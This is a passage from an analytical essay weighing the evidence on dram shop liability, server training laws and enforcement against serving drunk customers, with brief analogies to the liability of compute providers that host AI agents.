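The task force behind the review judges a body of evidence by the number of studies, the suitability of their designs, the quality of their execution, the consistency of their findings, and the size of the effect. The evidence on dram shop liability did well by these criteria. Nine of the eleven studies had designs in the top category. Five of the eleven had at most one threat to validity, such as a poorly measured outcome or a missing control, and the other six had between two and four. The reviewers excluded studies with five or more.

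In the same review, by contrast, they called the evidence on enforcement campaigns against overservice insufficient because they had only two studies and the results conflicted.

But a design could reach the top category without anything like a controlled experiment. It needed only a comparison group and data collected as events happened, which any study of official crash records has. The rules have no separate test for whether other laws were introduced at the same time, which is the main doubt about these studies. "Strong" therefore means that many acceptable studies found an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect is less certain, and no one has established that liability alone accounts for the 6.4%.

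Later endorsements add little evidence because they rely on the same studies. Temple University's *Alcohol, Drugs and Tobacco* (2019) rates dram shop liability "effective" based on this review. *Area-Level Social Determinants of Alcohol-Related Mortality*, a 2024 review, relies on models that use data from 1982 to 1988 when it discusses dram shop laws.

### Later estimates

Most of the newer work concerns drivers under 21. In 2016 NORC, a US research organization, announced results from Fell and colleagues, who had examined the many state laws that support the minimum drinking age of 21. They measured the ratio of drinking to sober drivers among drivers under 21 in fatal crashes. An advantage over counting deaths is that safer cars or a recession should reduce both groups, leaving the ratio about the same.

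Dram shop liability was associated with a 2.5% fall in the ratio, one of the smallest falls among the nine laws with a significant effect. Laws that help retailers deal with fake identification were associated with an 11.9% fall, and laws that take away under-age drinkers' driving licences with a 7.9% fall. The 2.5% figure is near the bottom of the range that the 2011 review found for young people.

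Fell also worked on *A comprehensive examination of U.S. laws enacted to reduce alcohol-related crashes* (2015), which used data from 1982 to 2010 and tried to account for as many influences as possible at once. In that analysis, dram shop laws did not appear to affect teenagers' crashes as much as policies on drinking itself or on the density of alcohol outlets. So even when studies share researchers and examine similar outcomes, the apparent importance of dram shop liability depends on the model, as Ruhm had found twenty years earlier. A small effect on teenagers would not be surprising in any case, since many get alcohol somewhere other than a bar.

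Recent studies of adults tend to combine alcohol policies into one score. Lira, Sarda and colleagues (2020) studied crash deaths that involved alcohol below the legal limit of 0.08%. In states with a policy score ten percentage points higher, the odds that a crash death involved alcohol below the limit, rather than no alcohol, were 9% lower. This supports the idea that alcohol policy affects road deaths, but a combined score cannot separate the effect of dram shop liability from the effects of the other policies.

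### Damages caps and newer methods

Nobody has shown whether the effect persists when states limit liability. Rammohan and colleagues warned that most of the studies they reviewed predated the caps on damages, shorter deadlines for suing and stricter standards of proof that states introduced in the late 1990s. The Community Guide still lists the effect of such limits as a gap in the evidence. The older estimates include some restricted liability, because legislatures had imposed limits in 1986, but nobody has separated the restricted states from the rest in a way that would answer the question.

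Statistical methods have also changed. In the standard regression, a state that already has liability can serve as a comparison for one that is just adopting it. This biases the estimate if a law's effect grows or fades over time. Suppose that state A adopted liability in 1983 and its bars are still becoming more careful, so that deaths there fall by 3% between 1985 and 1987. State B adopts liability in 1986, and its deaths fall by 5% over the same period, entirely because of the law. Compared with the change in A, B's law appears to prevent only 2% of deaths. If A's bars had instead become careless again and its deaths had risen by 3%, B's law would appear to prevent about 8%.

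Newer methods avoid these comparisons and check whether deaths were already falling before a law took effect. They have confirmed some older findings about road safety. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2024) found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants, in line with earlier work. Weaker laws, which require police to have another reason to stop the car, had smaller effects that varied with the statistical model.

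The evidence is weaker for zero-tolerance laws, which set a very low blood alcohol limit for under-age drivers. Fell and colleagues credited these laws with a 2.9% fall in the ratio they measured, but *Not a Sip* (Ramasco, 2024) compared counties before and after states adopted them and found no sizeable fall in deaths or injuries. The two results don't strictly conflict, because an effect of 2.9% on young drivers may be too small to notice in county death counts. Still, they show that a law listed as effective may show no benefit when studied with a different method.

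Nobody appears to have re-estimated the effect of dram shop liability in this way. The later limits on liability would provide a test. If liability saves lives by making bars careful, drunk-driving deaths should have risen in states that capped damages or made claims harder to prove, relative to states that did not.

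## What followed particular lawsuits, training laws and enforcement campaigns

Another way to test liability is to take an event with a known date, such as a well-publicized lawsuit, and see whether crashes changed in the following months. Researchers have done this for two lawsuits in Texas and a training law in Oregon. Others have studied campaigns by police or licensing agents to enforce laws against overservice, the sale of alcohol to visibly drunk people.

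### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with a forecast based on earlier data. In an invented example, several years of monthly counts show that crashes peak in summer and have been falling slowly. A model that accounts for both patterns predicts 1,500 crashes for the month after the event. If only 1,400 occur, the estimated effect is a 6.7% fall.

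In practice, researchers fit the model to all the months at once:

log(crashes) = pattern from earlier months + α × crashes in other states + β × event + error

where event is 0 before the date in question and 1 afterwards. As in a panel study, β is the estimated effect, and the α term does the work of the year effect.

Because this design relies on precise timing, a slow change in attitudes to drunk driving cannot easily explain a sudden drop. But β also includes the effect of anything else that began in the state at about the same time. For this reason, *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems* (Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues, 1990) left out North Carolina and analyzed only Texas. North Carolina courts accepted dram shop liability in a series of rulings between December 1982 and December 1983, but a major drunk-driving law took effect in October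 1983 and newspapers covered both subjects at once, so the study could not separate their effects.

### Two lawsuits in Texas

Before 1983, a Texas bar that served a drunk customer risked a fine or the loss of its licence, but no precedent existed for making it pay the victims. Two lawsuits challenged this. In one, an alcoholic drank for nearly three hours at a restaurant owned by the El Chico Corporation and then caused a crash that killed a young person, whose parent sued. In the other, a driver hit and killed a motorcyclist after drinking at a restaurant that offered free and cheap drinks.

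Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, studied how server liability affected crashes in Texas, using the other 47 contiguous states as a comparison. Police do not test every driver for alcohol, so Wagenaar and Holder counted single-vehicle night-time crashes that caused an injury or death, many of which involve drinking. In Texas, about three-quarters of fatal single-vehicle crashes involved a driver who had been drinking.

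Crashes fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second, or about 11.5% in total. The 1990 report by Holder and colleagues gives estimates for other events in the same model.

| Event | Date | Estimated change in crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawsuit | January 1983 | −6.6% | −11.3% to −1.5% |
| New drunk-driving law | January 1984 | −3.1% | −8.1% to +2.1% |
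| Second lawsuit | November 1984 | −5.3% | −10.1% to −0.2% |
| Appeals court revives both claims | June 1986 | +2.2% | −3.8% to +8.7% |
| Drinking age rises from 19 to 21 | September 1986 | −13.2% | −18.3% to −7.8% |
| Texas Supreme Court rules that bars have a duty to the public | June 1987 | −1.5% | −6.6% to +3.9% |

### Publicity rather than payouts

Payouts in these two cases cannot explain the declines. The trial courts dismissed both claims, and the appeals court did not revive them until more than three years after the first decline. When the state's highest court later ruled that bars must not serve people they know or should know are drunk, crashes did not detectably change.

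Holder and colleagues attribute the falls to publicity, which made bar owners believe they could be sued successfully. The *Houston Post* printed nothing about server liability from 1978 to 1982, then ran one to ten articles a year. The trade paper for Texas bars and liquor stores covered the subject in seven of its 22 issues in 1983. One front-page headline, in type an inch high, read "Retailer Sued for $300,000 for Selling to Driver in Fatal Auto Accident".

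If publicity alone had caused the falls, the effect should have faded as the coverage did. The researchers tested whether the effect was sudden but temporary, gradual, or sudden and lasting, and a sudden, lasting effect fitted best. This is weak evidence of a permanent change, because the second suit came only 22 months after the first and the newspapers kept covering the subject.

Publicity about the lawsuits may also have influenced drivers. Stories about a restaurant being sued over a death also told readers that a drunk driver had killed someone, and some may have decided to take a taxi. The researchers found that general coverage of drunk driving was about the same in 1982, 1983 and 1984, so a broader campaign is unlikely to explain the first decline. But they had no data on how Texas bars served customers before and after the suits.

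The Texas result suggests that a credible threat of liability could change compute providers' conduct years before anyone collects damages. It does not show how long the effect would last if courts later rejected the claims, as Maryland's did.

### Doubts about the Texas result

The change in the drinking age directly affected only people aged 19 and 20, yet its estimated effect was a 13.2% fall in crashes among drivers of all ages, twice the estimate for either lawsuit. This suggests that the model left out something else that affected crashes. It included no measure of the Texas economy or of how far people drove, although the state's oil industry went from boom to slump in these years. If the drinking-age estimate includes the effect of something else that happened in 1986, the lawsuit estimates could have the same problem.

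The filing dates are also uncertain. The report gives them as January 1983 and November 1984, but its chronology lists the drinking under the first date and the motorcyclist's death under the second. One or both suits may therefore have been filed later than the dates used in the model.

The theory's prediction was also imprecise. Four legal events could have made bars more careful, and crashes fell after two of them, though each drop could have been close to zero. If crashes had fallen after the court rulings instead, that would also have looked like support for liability. Holder and colleagues called the reductions "rather modest" and asked for similar research in other states.

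In September 1987, the Texas legislature added a safe harbour that protected employers from liability for illegal sales by staff who had attended an approved training course, provided the employers had not encouraged the sales. Holder and colleagues thought incentives like this had more potential than liability alone, but the model does not estimate the new law's effect separately.

### Compulsory training in Oregon

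A 1985 Oregon law required everyone who served alcohol to take a one-day course on the effects of alcohol, the law, and how to deal with a customer who is drinking too much. Training began in late 1986. New servers had to pass a test to get a permit, and existing servers took the course when their five-year permits expired. The share of servers and managers trained therefore rose gradually, from about 20% at the end of 1987 to 53% at the end of 1989.

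*Mandated Server Training and Alcohol-Involved Traffic Crashes* (Holder and Wagenaar, 1994) used much the same method as in Texas, with crash data from 1976 to 1989. It controlled for two earlier drunk-driving laws and for fatal crashes in the other 47 contiguous states. The estimated fall in single-vehicle night-time crashes was 4% after six months, 11% after a year, 18% after two years and 23% after three.

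This looks like a dose-response pattern, in which more training leads to fewer crashes, and that would be good evidence of cause and effect. But the pattern comes partly from the way the researchers built the model. They estimated a single coefficient and multiplied it by the share of servers trained:

change in crashes = e^(ω × share trained) − 1

A fall of 23% with 53% trained implies that ω is about −0.49. The formula then gives a fall of about 18% with 40% trained, regardless of what happened to crashes that year. The study did not estimate the effect separately for each year, so the four percentages are not independent findings. Any other cause that gradually reduced crashes in Oregon after 1986 would also have looked like an effect of training.

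The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If three-quarters of these crashes involved drinking, as in fatal crashes in Texas, and half of the drinking drivers came from bars or restaurants, those drivers would account for about 37% of the crashes. To reduce the total by 23%, training half the servers would have had to prevent about 60% of the crashes these drivers caused. With every server trained, the formula predicts a 39% fall, which is more than these drivers' entire share of the crashes.

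Holder and Wagenaar did not expect the early results to continue unchanged. They suggested that the law's novelty might have increased its effect, that later trainees might be harder to influence, and that servers might forget what they had learned. They also had no records of how servers in Oregon behaved before and after training. In a state survey, 68% of trainees reported improvements in their own behavior, knowledge or attitudes, but self-reports from people who have just taken a compulsory course are weak evidence that it worked. *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* (2000), a review of prevention research, warns that it is difficult to know whether the training law caused the whole 23% fall.

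California began requiring server training in 2022, and its alcohol regulator publishes the Oregon paper on its website. The paper's method would be hard to apply to California's law, because the pandemic had just disrupted both bars and traffic, making a forecast based on earlier years unreliable.

### Enforcement in Michigan and Washington State

Police and licensing agents rarely enforce the laws against serving obviously drunk customers. In a national survey reported by the University of Minnesota (2023), the share of police agencies that enforced them fell slightly, from 24.8% in 2010 to 23.8% in 2019.

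In Washtenaw County, Michigan, undercover officers visited bars and then sent the owners reports so they would know enforcement was under way. Researchers sent in actors pretending to be drunk and measured how often staff refused to serve them. The refusal rate rose from 17.5% to 54.3%, then fell to 41%. It also rose in a comparison county, from 11.5% to 32.7%, so much of the increase in Washtenaw may have had other causes.

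Rammohan and colleagues estimated that service to the actors had fallen by a net 14.8% after a year. The share of arrested drunk drivers who had their last drink at a targeted bar fell by 36.3% relative to the comparison.

The campaign cost $84,296 in 2009 dollars, according to an analysis by Levy and Miller that Rammohan and colleagues summarize. Levy and Miller estimated that it saved about $800,000 in medical costs, and $16.6 million once they included property damage, lost work, pain and lost quality of life. That is a return of $196 for each dollar spent, or about $95 if only the benefits to third parties count. The campaign would have been worth the money even if it had prevented only a tenth as much harm as they estimated. But the cost figure covers only the police, not the bars' lost sales. The estimates also depend on one county's results, and displacement would reduce the benefits.

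A later campaign in Washington State produced the opposite result with the actors. *A Campaign to Reduce Impaired Driving Through Retail-Oriented Enforcement in Washington State* (Ramirez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in 20 bars and restaurants that arrested drivers had often named as the place of their last drink. Ten were randomly assigned to receive warning letters, an offer of free training and frequent inspections. Service to the actors at these ten rose by 82.6% relative to the other ten, while arrests of drivers who named the targeted bars fell by 31.2%.

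The 82.6% increase is less alarming than it sounds because it comes from so few bars. Before the campaign, five of the ten targeted bars served the actors, and afterwards eight of the nine still open did. In the comparison group, eight of ten bars served them in the first round and seven of nine in the second. If two more of the targeted bars had served the actors in the first round, the increase would have been 30%. The researchers considered the groups too small for a test of statistical significance.

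It is also doubtful that the campaign reduced arrests. Monthly arrests in which the targeted bars were named averaged 11.4 before the campaign and 7.3 after it, compared with 7.2 and 6.7 for the other bars. Although the bars were assigned at random, the targeted ones started with many more arrests, and unusually high numbers tend to fall without any intervention. The report contradicts itself on whether the difference was statistically significant.

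The campaign may also have been too mild. Agents made 102 unannounced inspections of the targeted bars in the first six months, but they identified themselves to the manager on arrival, which gave staff good reason to follow the rules during the visit. They carried out only six undercover investigations and issued six citations. Only two of the ten bars accepted the free training. The comparison bars received 48 inspections over the same period.

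Rammohan and colleagues called the evidence on enforcement insufficient because these two studies conflict, which does not mean that enforcement fails. One campaign had favorable results on every measure, and the other had mixed results from a very small sample. A third study could have shifted the evidence for or against enforcement.

### New Mexico and Minnesota

Further evidence, from New Mexico, was published after the review. The state increased enforcement in 2006, and citations for overservice rose from 55 in the first half of that year to 203 in the first half of 2007. The state could suspend a bar's licence for a first violation and revoke it after three in a year.

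*Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018) used telephone surveys of people who had recently had at least five drinks on one occasion. Among those who had done so in a bar or restaurant, the share who had eight or more drinks fell from 42.1% in 2004–2005 to 22.6% in 2007–2008. Among those who drank at home or elsewhere, the share hardly changed, from 37.8% to 37.9%. A recession or a statewide advertising campaign should have affected both groups, so this comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after study.

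However, it does not rule out that heavy drinkers moved from bars to other places. The bar group shrank from 21% of the sample to 16%. If everyone who left it was a heavy drinker, that alone would have reduced the share of the remaining group having eight or more drinks to about 24%, close to the figure the survey found. The extra heavy drinkers would have been hard to notice in the much larger group that drank elsewhere. This assumption is extreme, but the survey cannot test it because it did not follow the same people over time. Moving heavy drinkers from bars to their homes might still reduce drunk driving, though it would not reduce their drinking.

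Minnesota tried a weaker measure, a "place of last drink" program in which officers who attend a crash or other alcohol-related incident ask the people involved where they had been drinking. Police can then contact bars whose names come up repeatedly and may impose training or penalties. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the program did not appear to reduce overservice. It was tested at a bad time, since bars were short of staff during the pandemic and overservice rose everywhere, according to Newswise, a research news service. The researchers suggested combining the program with more enforcement, server training or publicity. The result is relevant to hosts of AI agents because the program resembles a system for forwarding abuse complaints, in which the seller learns of a problem but a penalty isn't certain.

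### Lawsuits, training and inspections compared

The estimates above do not show which approach works best. Oregon's 23% is larger than the combined effect of the Texas lawsuits, but it is the least plausible figure. The enforcement studies mostly measured service or arrests rather than crashes.

The approaches differ more clearly in the incentives they create. Lawsuits threaten a bar with a large but rare loss and let it choose how to avoid one, whether by refusing drinks, ending happy hour or calling taxis. A training law applies to every server, including those whose employers have no assets to lose. But it does not change what the bar earns from another round or what the server earns in tips, so it should work best where servers want to refuse service but do not know how.

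Inspections make penalties more frequent, but the penalty must also be large enough to deter. In the earlier example, a bar makes $15 from serving a drunk customer three more drinks. A $500 fine, the maximum for a first offence in Texas before 1983, deters the sale only if at least 3% of such sales lead to a fine. A bar with 300 such customers a year would have to be fined at least nine times a year. Few places enforce the law that often, so the threat to a bar's licence probably matters more than the fine.

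States combine these approaches, so the studies cannot separate their effects. Oregon's course taught servers and managers about their legal liability, so some may have become more careful because they feared a lawsuit. In Monroe County, New York, the share of customers at the targeted bars who were drunk fell from 44% to 27% during a program that combined training with enforcement visits. In a report on this program and a similar one in Cleveland, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the evidence pointed to less intoxication at bars, but the report cannot show whether the training would have worked without the visits.

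## How liability changed server training and refusal

The Texas and Oregon studies counted crashes but had no records of how staff treated drunk customers. Researchers have studied that by surveying managers and servers, and by sending in actors who pretend to be drunk and try to buy a drink. The surveys suggest that fear of a lawsuit makes bars more careful. But the actors usually got their drinks, and training alone rarely changed that.

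### Managers who expected lawsuits

*Liability, Risk Perceptions, and Precautions at Bars* (Sloan, Liang and colleagues, 2000) used a 1996 telephone survey of bar owners and managers in 48 states. Of 1,156 eligible bars, 778 took part. Interviewers asked them to rate, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 5 ("very likely"), how likely the bar was to be sued if it served obviously drunk adults. They asked the same about citations from the police, the state alcohol regulator and alcohol law enforcement agencies.

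The average answer was 2.8 for a lawsuit and 3.2 for a police citation. Managers in states with strict dram shop laws were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer "very likely" to the lawsuit question than managers in states with no such law. The study counted a law as strict if it favored victims on at least three of five points, such as having no special cap on damages.

The survey also covered five precautions: banning staff from drinking at work, checking job applicants' references, giving staff written serving procedures, covering legal risks and identification in training, and helping drunk customers get home safely. Managers who thought a lawsuit more likely reported more of the first four. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 2 percentage point increase in the chance that the bar banned staff from drinking at work. The increase was 4 percentage points for checking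 references and 5 for written procedures. Managers who were more afraid of the police or the regulator did not report more precautions.

These differences are small. The estimates imply that a strict law raises the average answer by roughly 0.4 points on the scale, which would raise the share of bars with written procedures by about 2 percentage points. In the survey, 61% of bars already had such procedures.

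Insurance discounts were more strongly associated with bars' practices. Bars whose insurers gave a discount for server training were 18 percentage points more likely to cover all seven training topics in the survey, and 13 points more likely to have written procedures. This fits the theory that tying premiums to conduct preserves the incentive to take care, though bars that already trained their staff may have sought out insurers that offered the discount.

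Sloan and colleagues also estimated that, in a community of 100,000 people, a strict law on bars' liability was 100 times as effective as an extra $10 million for the police at getting bars to add another service for drunk customers, such as calling a cab. This estimate deserves little weight, because neither fear of lawsuits nor fear of the police had a statistically clear effect on those services.

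Cautious managers might both overestimate the chance of a lawsuit and take more precautions, even if liability had no effect on them. To check for this, the researchers added up each manager's answers about other threats, such as a citation for overcrowding, and controlled for the total. Most of the results still held. The researchers also argued that if the survey had measured only general caution, fear of lawsuits should not have stood out from the other fears.

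### What the servers reported

The project also interviewed employees of the same bars, without their managers present. Liang, Sloan and Stout (2004), in *Precaution, compensation, and threats of sanction*, found that employees were less likely to serve irresponsibly when their manager thought a lawsuit relatively likely. This is better evidence than the managers' answers alone, because the managers rated the threat while their employees described the serving. The threat may not explain the difference, though, since cautious managers could also have hired cautious staff.

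The threat of a lawsuit affected only some precautions. Criminal and administrative law appeared to have no deterrent effect overall. According to Rammohan and colleagues' summary of the study, more enforcement tended not to be associated with more responsible service.

Enforcement could still work. Of the managers surveyed, 62% said the police never came into their bar, so the study mostly compared low levels of enforcement with one another. Managers thought a police citation was slightly more likely than a lawsuit, so if lawsuits worried them more, the reason was probably the size of the possible loss.

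*Drinkers, Drivers, and Bartenders* (2000), by Sloan, Stout and colleagues, covers the surveys alongside liability insurance and road deaths. It brings together how the law affects servers and how servers affect crashes, but it is by the same team, so it does not independently confirm the surveys.

### Bars in high- and low-liability states

Holder and colleagues, who studied the Texas lawsuits, also used a postal survey of bars and restaurants in nine states. A panel of legal experts had rated liability as high in four of the states (Indiana, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and South Carolina) and low in the other five (Arkansas, Delaware, Kansas, Maryland and Nevada).

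Managers in the high-liability states were much more likely to know of lawsuits against bars and to describe the legal climate as hostile. They were less likely to offer happy hours or two-for-one drinks. But their staff were no more likely to have had formal training in refusing drunk customers or minors. If anything, this training was slightly more common in the low-liability states.

Businesses in the high-liability states reported refusing drunk customers more often. After the researchers allowed for differences between businesses, managers who believed they could be sued reported more refusals, as did managers of bars and clubs. However, a careful bar could report fewer refusals than a careless one, because ending its happy hour may leave it with fewer drunk customers to refuse.

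Only 11.7% of the businesses replied, and managers who worried about lawsuits may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about them. This makes the survey much weaker evidence than the one by Sloan and colleagues.

### The limits of self-reports

Focus groups from the same decade give a less favorable picture of bar management. For *Alcohol outlet workers and managers*, Gehan and colleagues (1999) spoke with managers, bartenders, waiting staff and security staff. The staff had received more training than the managers and felt more responsible for customers' behavior. The staff wanted written policies, but few staff or managers said their establishment had any.

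In the telephone survey, by contrast, 61% of managers said they gave staff written serving procedures. The two samples differ, and focus groups cannot measure how common a practice is. Managers may also have described their bars the way they would want a court to see them, or handed out procedures that staff did not remember.

Training seems to have become more common since then. In six later focus groups with 42 people, *Attitudes and Practices Regarding Responsible Beverage Service* (2017) found that many managers and staff had experience with training programs.

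Surveys are a good way to learn whether managers know the law and fear a lawsuit, but they don't reliably show whether busy servers refuse drunk customers. A server may not remember, may not have noticed that the customer was drunk, or may not want to admit to breaking the law.

### Tests with actors

A pseudo-patron is an actor who plays a drunk or under-age customer to test whether staff refuse service. Toomey, Wagenaar and colleagues used this method in 24 Minnesota bars in 1997 for *Alcohol Sales to Pseudo-Intoxicated Bar Patrons* (1999). Ten judges, most with hospitality experience, watched applicants for the role perform, and the researchers chose the three men who seemed most convincingly and obviously drunk.

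Before each visit, the actor sprayed himself with whiskey and rumpled his hair and clothes. He staggered to the bar, slurred confused questions, and ordered a double vodka. If the server refused, he asked for a beer. If he got a drink, he staggered towards the restroom, left the drink on the way, and came back to order another about ten minutes after the first. An observer who had entered separately watched the server, and the actor and observer both wrote down what happened.

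The actors got a first drink on 43 of 63 visits (68%) and a second on 23 of those 43. Staff served them in 62% of all 106 attempts. On five further visits, door or service staff turned the actor away before he could order. Counting those visits as refusals lowers the first-drink rate only to 63%.

Tests elsewhere have given very different results. *Compliance to the Alcohol Law* (Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán, 2020) reports tests of the bars at a Swedish music festival and collects rates from earlier studies.

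| Setting | Share of attempts in which staff served the actor |
|---|---|
| Minnesota bars, 1997 | 62% |
| Bars in countries other than Sweden, three studies | 82–86% |
| Sports stadiums, two studies | 74–75% |
| Stockholm bars before a prevention program | 95% |
| Stockholm bars three years later | 53% |
| Stockholm bars five years later | 30% |
| Swedish music festival, 2017 | 26.9% |

At the festival, two actors made 52 attempts to buy beer at 12 bars, and staff served them 14 times. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 50% before 9 pm to 10% after 11 pm. Feltmann and colleagues suggested that different staff worked the early shifts, that staff thought less about drunkenness early in the evening, or that the festival's 40 or so alcohol inspectors were at the bars more often later.

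The observers judged that nearly every server noticed the actor's condition when he tried to buy a beer. At least 13 of the 14 servers who sold him one must therefore have noticed, so missing the signs does not explain those sales.

Rates from different studies are not strictly comparable, because the actors and scripts differ. Even within the festival study, staff served one actor in 15% of his attempts and the other in 40%, although that gap could be due to chance. The actors are also easy to refuse, because they are strangers, come to the bar alone, and look obviously drunk. A regular who hides his drunkenness well, or who is buying a round for friends, is probably harder to refuse.

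Researchers could test compute providers in a similar way by renting a server, running a harmless agent that shows agreed warning signs, and recording whether anyone intervenes.

### Trials of server training

A typical course for servers covers the law, the early signs of drunkenness and ways to deal with a drunk customer. *Interventions in the alcohol server setting for preventing injuries* (Ker and Chinnock, 2008), the main review of this research, found 23 studies of measures in bars and similar places. Sixteen of them tested training, with courses lasting from an hour or two to two days. Eight of the 23 studies assigned bars or servers at random. The review rated the studies' quality as poor overall and found too little good evidence to say whether such measures prevent injuries. It did not cover liability laws, so its findings are not evidence against dram shop liability.

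Training sometimes improved how servers behaved. In a randomized trial by Gliksman (1993), observers scored servers' responses to six staged situations. Scores rose by 6.5 points in bars with training and hardly changed in the others. McKnight (1991) also found a significant improvement, but Howard-Pitney (1991) and Saltz (1997) did not.

Refusals were harder to change. Three studies compared the change in refusals between bars with and without a program, and none found a significant difference. In one, by Lang (1998), trained bars refused the actors on 1 of 11 visits before the course and 3 of 14 afterwards. Untrained bars refused them on 1 of 14 visits both times. The trained bars may have improved, but there were too few visits to tell. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* (2004), an earlier review, also concludes that rates of illegal sales rarely change significantly after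 training.

Breath tests on real customers gave mixed results too. In a randomized trial by Johnsson (2003), customers' average blood alcohol fell by 0.011 percentage points more in bars with trained staff than in bars without. In a randomized trial by Krass (1994), 27% of customers at trained bars had blood alcohol above 0.1% afterwards, compared with 20% at untrained bars.

Many programs did not reach all the staff. In the eight training studies that reported coverage, three programs trained everybody, one trained 84%, and the other four trained 50% to 60%. A drunk customer at a bar with partial coverage could easily meet an untrained server. Ker and Chinnock suggested that compulsory programs might work better for this reason, and Oregon's training law was the only compulsory program in their review.

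Most trials could not show how long any improvement lasted. Except in one Stockholm study, researchers ran their final tests of how servers treated actors playing drunk customers within six months of the program.

### Training the managers

If servers lack support, training their managers might do more good. A Minnesota program called Alcohol Risk Management (ARM) advised owners and managers individually on their bar's risks, the law, policies to prevent illegal sales, and communication with staff. *Project ARM* (Toomey, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2001) reports the first trial, which compared five bars in the program with nine others, without random assignment. It was one of the three studies that found no significant difference in refusals.

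In a later and larger trial, reported in *A randomized trial to evaluate a management training program*, Toomey, Erickson and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned establishments to the full program or a shorter version, then sent in actors one month and three months afterwards. The rate of sales to the actors fell at first but had returned to its earlier level by three months.

The program does not seem to have changed how the bars were run, either. According to Ker and Chinnock, the two groups reported no significant differences in their policies and practices at follow-up. Low attendance cannot explain this result, because 85% of the establishments assigned to the full course for managers completed it.

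A newer program, S-STOP, combines online training for staff with confidential feedback to managers on how their bar served an actor posing as an obviously impaired patron. Its trial, listed on Veeva as *Stop Service To Obviously-Impaired Patrons*, will measure how many managers use the program and whether heavier use is associated with less overservice. Managers who receive the feedback can no longer say they didn't know how their staff handled such patrons, but it carries no penalty.

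### Stockholm's STAD program

The largest fall in service to actors playing drunk customers came in Stockholm, where the STAD program combined server training with tougher enforcement and a coalition of local organizations. Swedish law makes servers personally responsible for refusing obviously drunk customers, and those who serve them risk a fine or up to six months in prison. Servers who took the course therefore had a stronger reason to apply it than training alone would give.

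Stockholm bars served the actors in 95% of attempts before the program, 53% three years later and 30% after five years. According to research that Feltmann and colleagues also report, STAD reduced alcohol-related violence by 29% and produced benefits worth 39 times its cost.

But it is uncertain how much of the change in serving STAD caused. Ker and Chinnock report no significant difference in refusals between the program area and the comparison area after three years. Refusals had apparently risen in both. Publicity, inspections or trained staff may have spread to the comparison area, in which case the comparison understates the program's effect. Something else in Stockholm may also have made bars stricter.

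*A systematic review of interventions that impact alcohol and other drug-related harms* (Eassey, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) covers 100 studies of entertainment venues and festivals, published from 2010 to 2021. Combined programs had the best record, with favorable results for 84% of criminal justice outcomes, such as assaults, and 62% of health outcomes. These percentages count favorable results but don't measure their size. Many of the programs also restricted opening hours or banned certain drinks, which can reduce harm even if servers never refuse anyone.

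STAD relied on criminal and administrative penalties, so it is not direct evidence for dram shop liability. The same kinds of penalties appeared ineffective in the US survey. The difference may be that Stockholm's bars had reason to expect enforcement, whereas most US managers said the police never came in.

### Why staff still serve drunk customers

Liang and colleagues found that employees earned more when they served alcohol in ways likely to lead to drunk driving, but serving in ways likely to prevent it did not raise their earnings. They suggested that lawsuits may deter less where servers live mostly on tips, because refusing a customer puts those tips at risk.

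In Minnesota, some servers did not look at the actor when he ordered, and others seemed too busy to notice his behavior, although customers commented on it in nearly every bar. Toomey and colleagues suggested having more staff on busy nights and training servers to watch a customer for 20 to 30 seconds before taking an order. The festival bars were mostly calm, which may partly explain their low rate of service.

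Servers may fail to refuse drunk customers because the signs are unclear. Real customers are often less obviously drunk than the actors, and a server may see them only briefly. On 15 of the 63 Minnesota visits, the server sold the first drink without comment, then remarked on the actor's drunkenness and refused the second. Some of these servers may not have noticed it until the second order.

Fear of conflict is a plausible reason for servers to serve someone they should refuse, since a refused customer may argue or become violent. In the 1996 survey, 44% of managers said there had been a fight on their premises in the past year, and the Minnesota researchers stopped visiting one bar because of the physical risk to the actors. The tests did not measure this fear, because the researchers could not interview servers afterwards without revealing that they were testing the bars.

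Servers got little support from managers when they refused service. Staff in Gehan and colleagues' groups wanted written policies, which would let a server blame the house rules for a refusal. In Minnesota, a manager or colleague directly helped with only three of the 40 refusals. Most servers refused alone, usually by simply saying no.

Some servers also seemed willing to compromise. One told the actor, "I'll just give you one", and another refused him a double vodka but offered to sell him a beer. Training servers to recognize drunkenness would not have changed these decisions.

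### Reconciling the surveys with the tests

The surveys and the tests mostly measured different things. The managers' survey covered five precautions, and refusing to serve drunk customers was not one of them. A bar that fears lawsuits can drop its happy hour, write down its procedures and call taxis, yet still serve an actor pretending to be drunk. Some of these steps could prevent crashes even if bars do not refuse service more often.

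Some sales recorded as failures in the actor tests may also have involved a precaution that liability encourages, which is asking whether the customer is driving. Twice in Minnesota, a server who had noticed that the actor seemed drunk asked whether he was driving, and sold him a double vodka when he said no. The sale was still illegal, but a server worried mainly about a crash and a lawsuit had a reason to ask, and the actor's answer removed much of that risk.

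The training trials did not test liability either. They gave some servers more knowledge but left the penalties unchanged. A new liability rule would raise the expected cost of serving even if nobody was trained. Liability should help most where staff know how to refuse but have no reason to. Stockholm combined training with penalties, which may be why its results look better than those of most training trials.

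High rates of service to the actors also do not rule out an effect from liability. Minnesota bars, which had to carry dram shop insurance, served the actors in 62% of attempts even though victims could sue. Without liability, the rate might have been the same or higher, perhaps 75%, and the study could not show which.

A modest effect would be easy to miss. If liability reduced the rate from 65% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 1,500 visits to bars with liability, and as many to bars without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lang's trial had 14 or fewer visits to each group in each round.

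Researchers could test the effect of liability directly by sending the same actors to similar bars on both sides of a state border, such as the one between Maryland, which has no dram shop liability, and Pennsylvania, which has it. Nobody appears to have tried this. The researchers would need to record offers of taxis as well as refusals, because liability may have changed one more than the other.

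## Where dram shop liability failed: proof, caps, insurance and displacement

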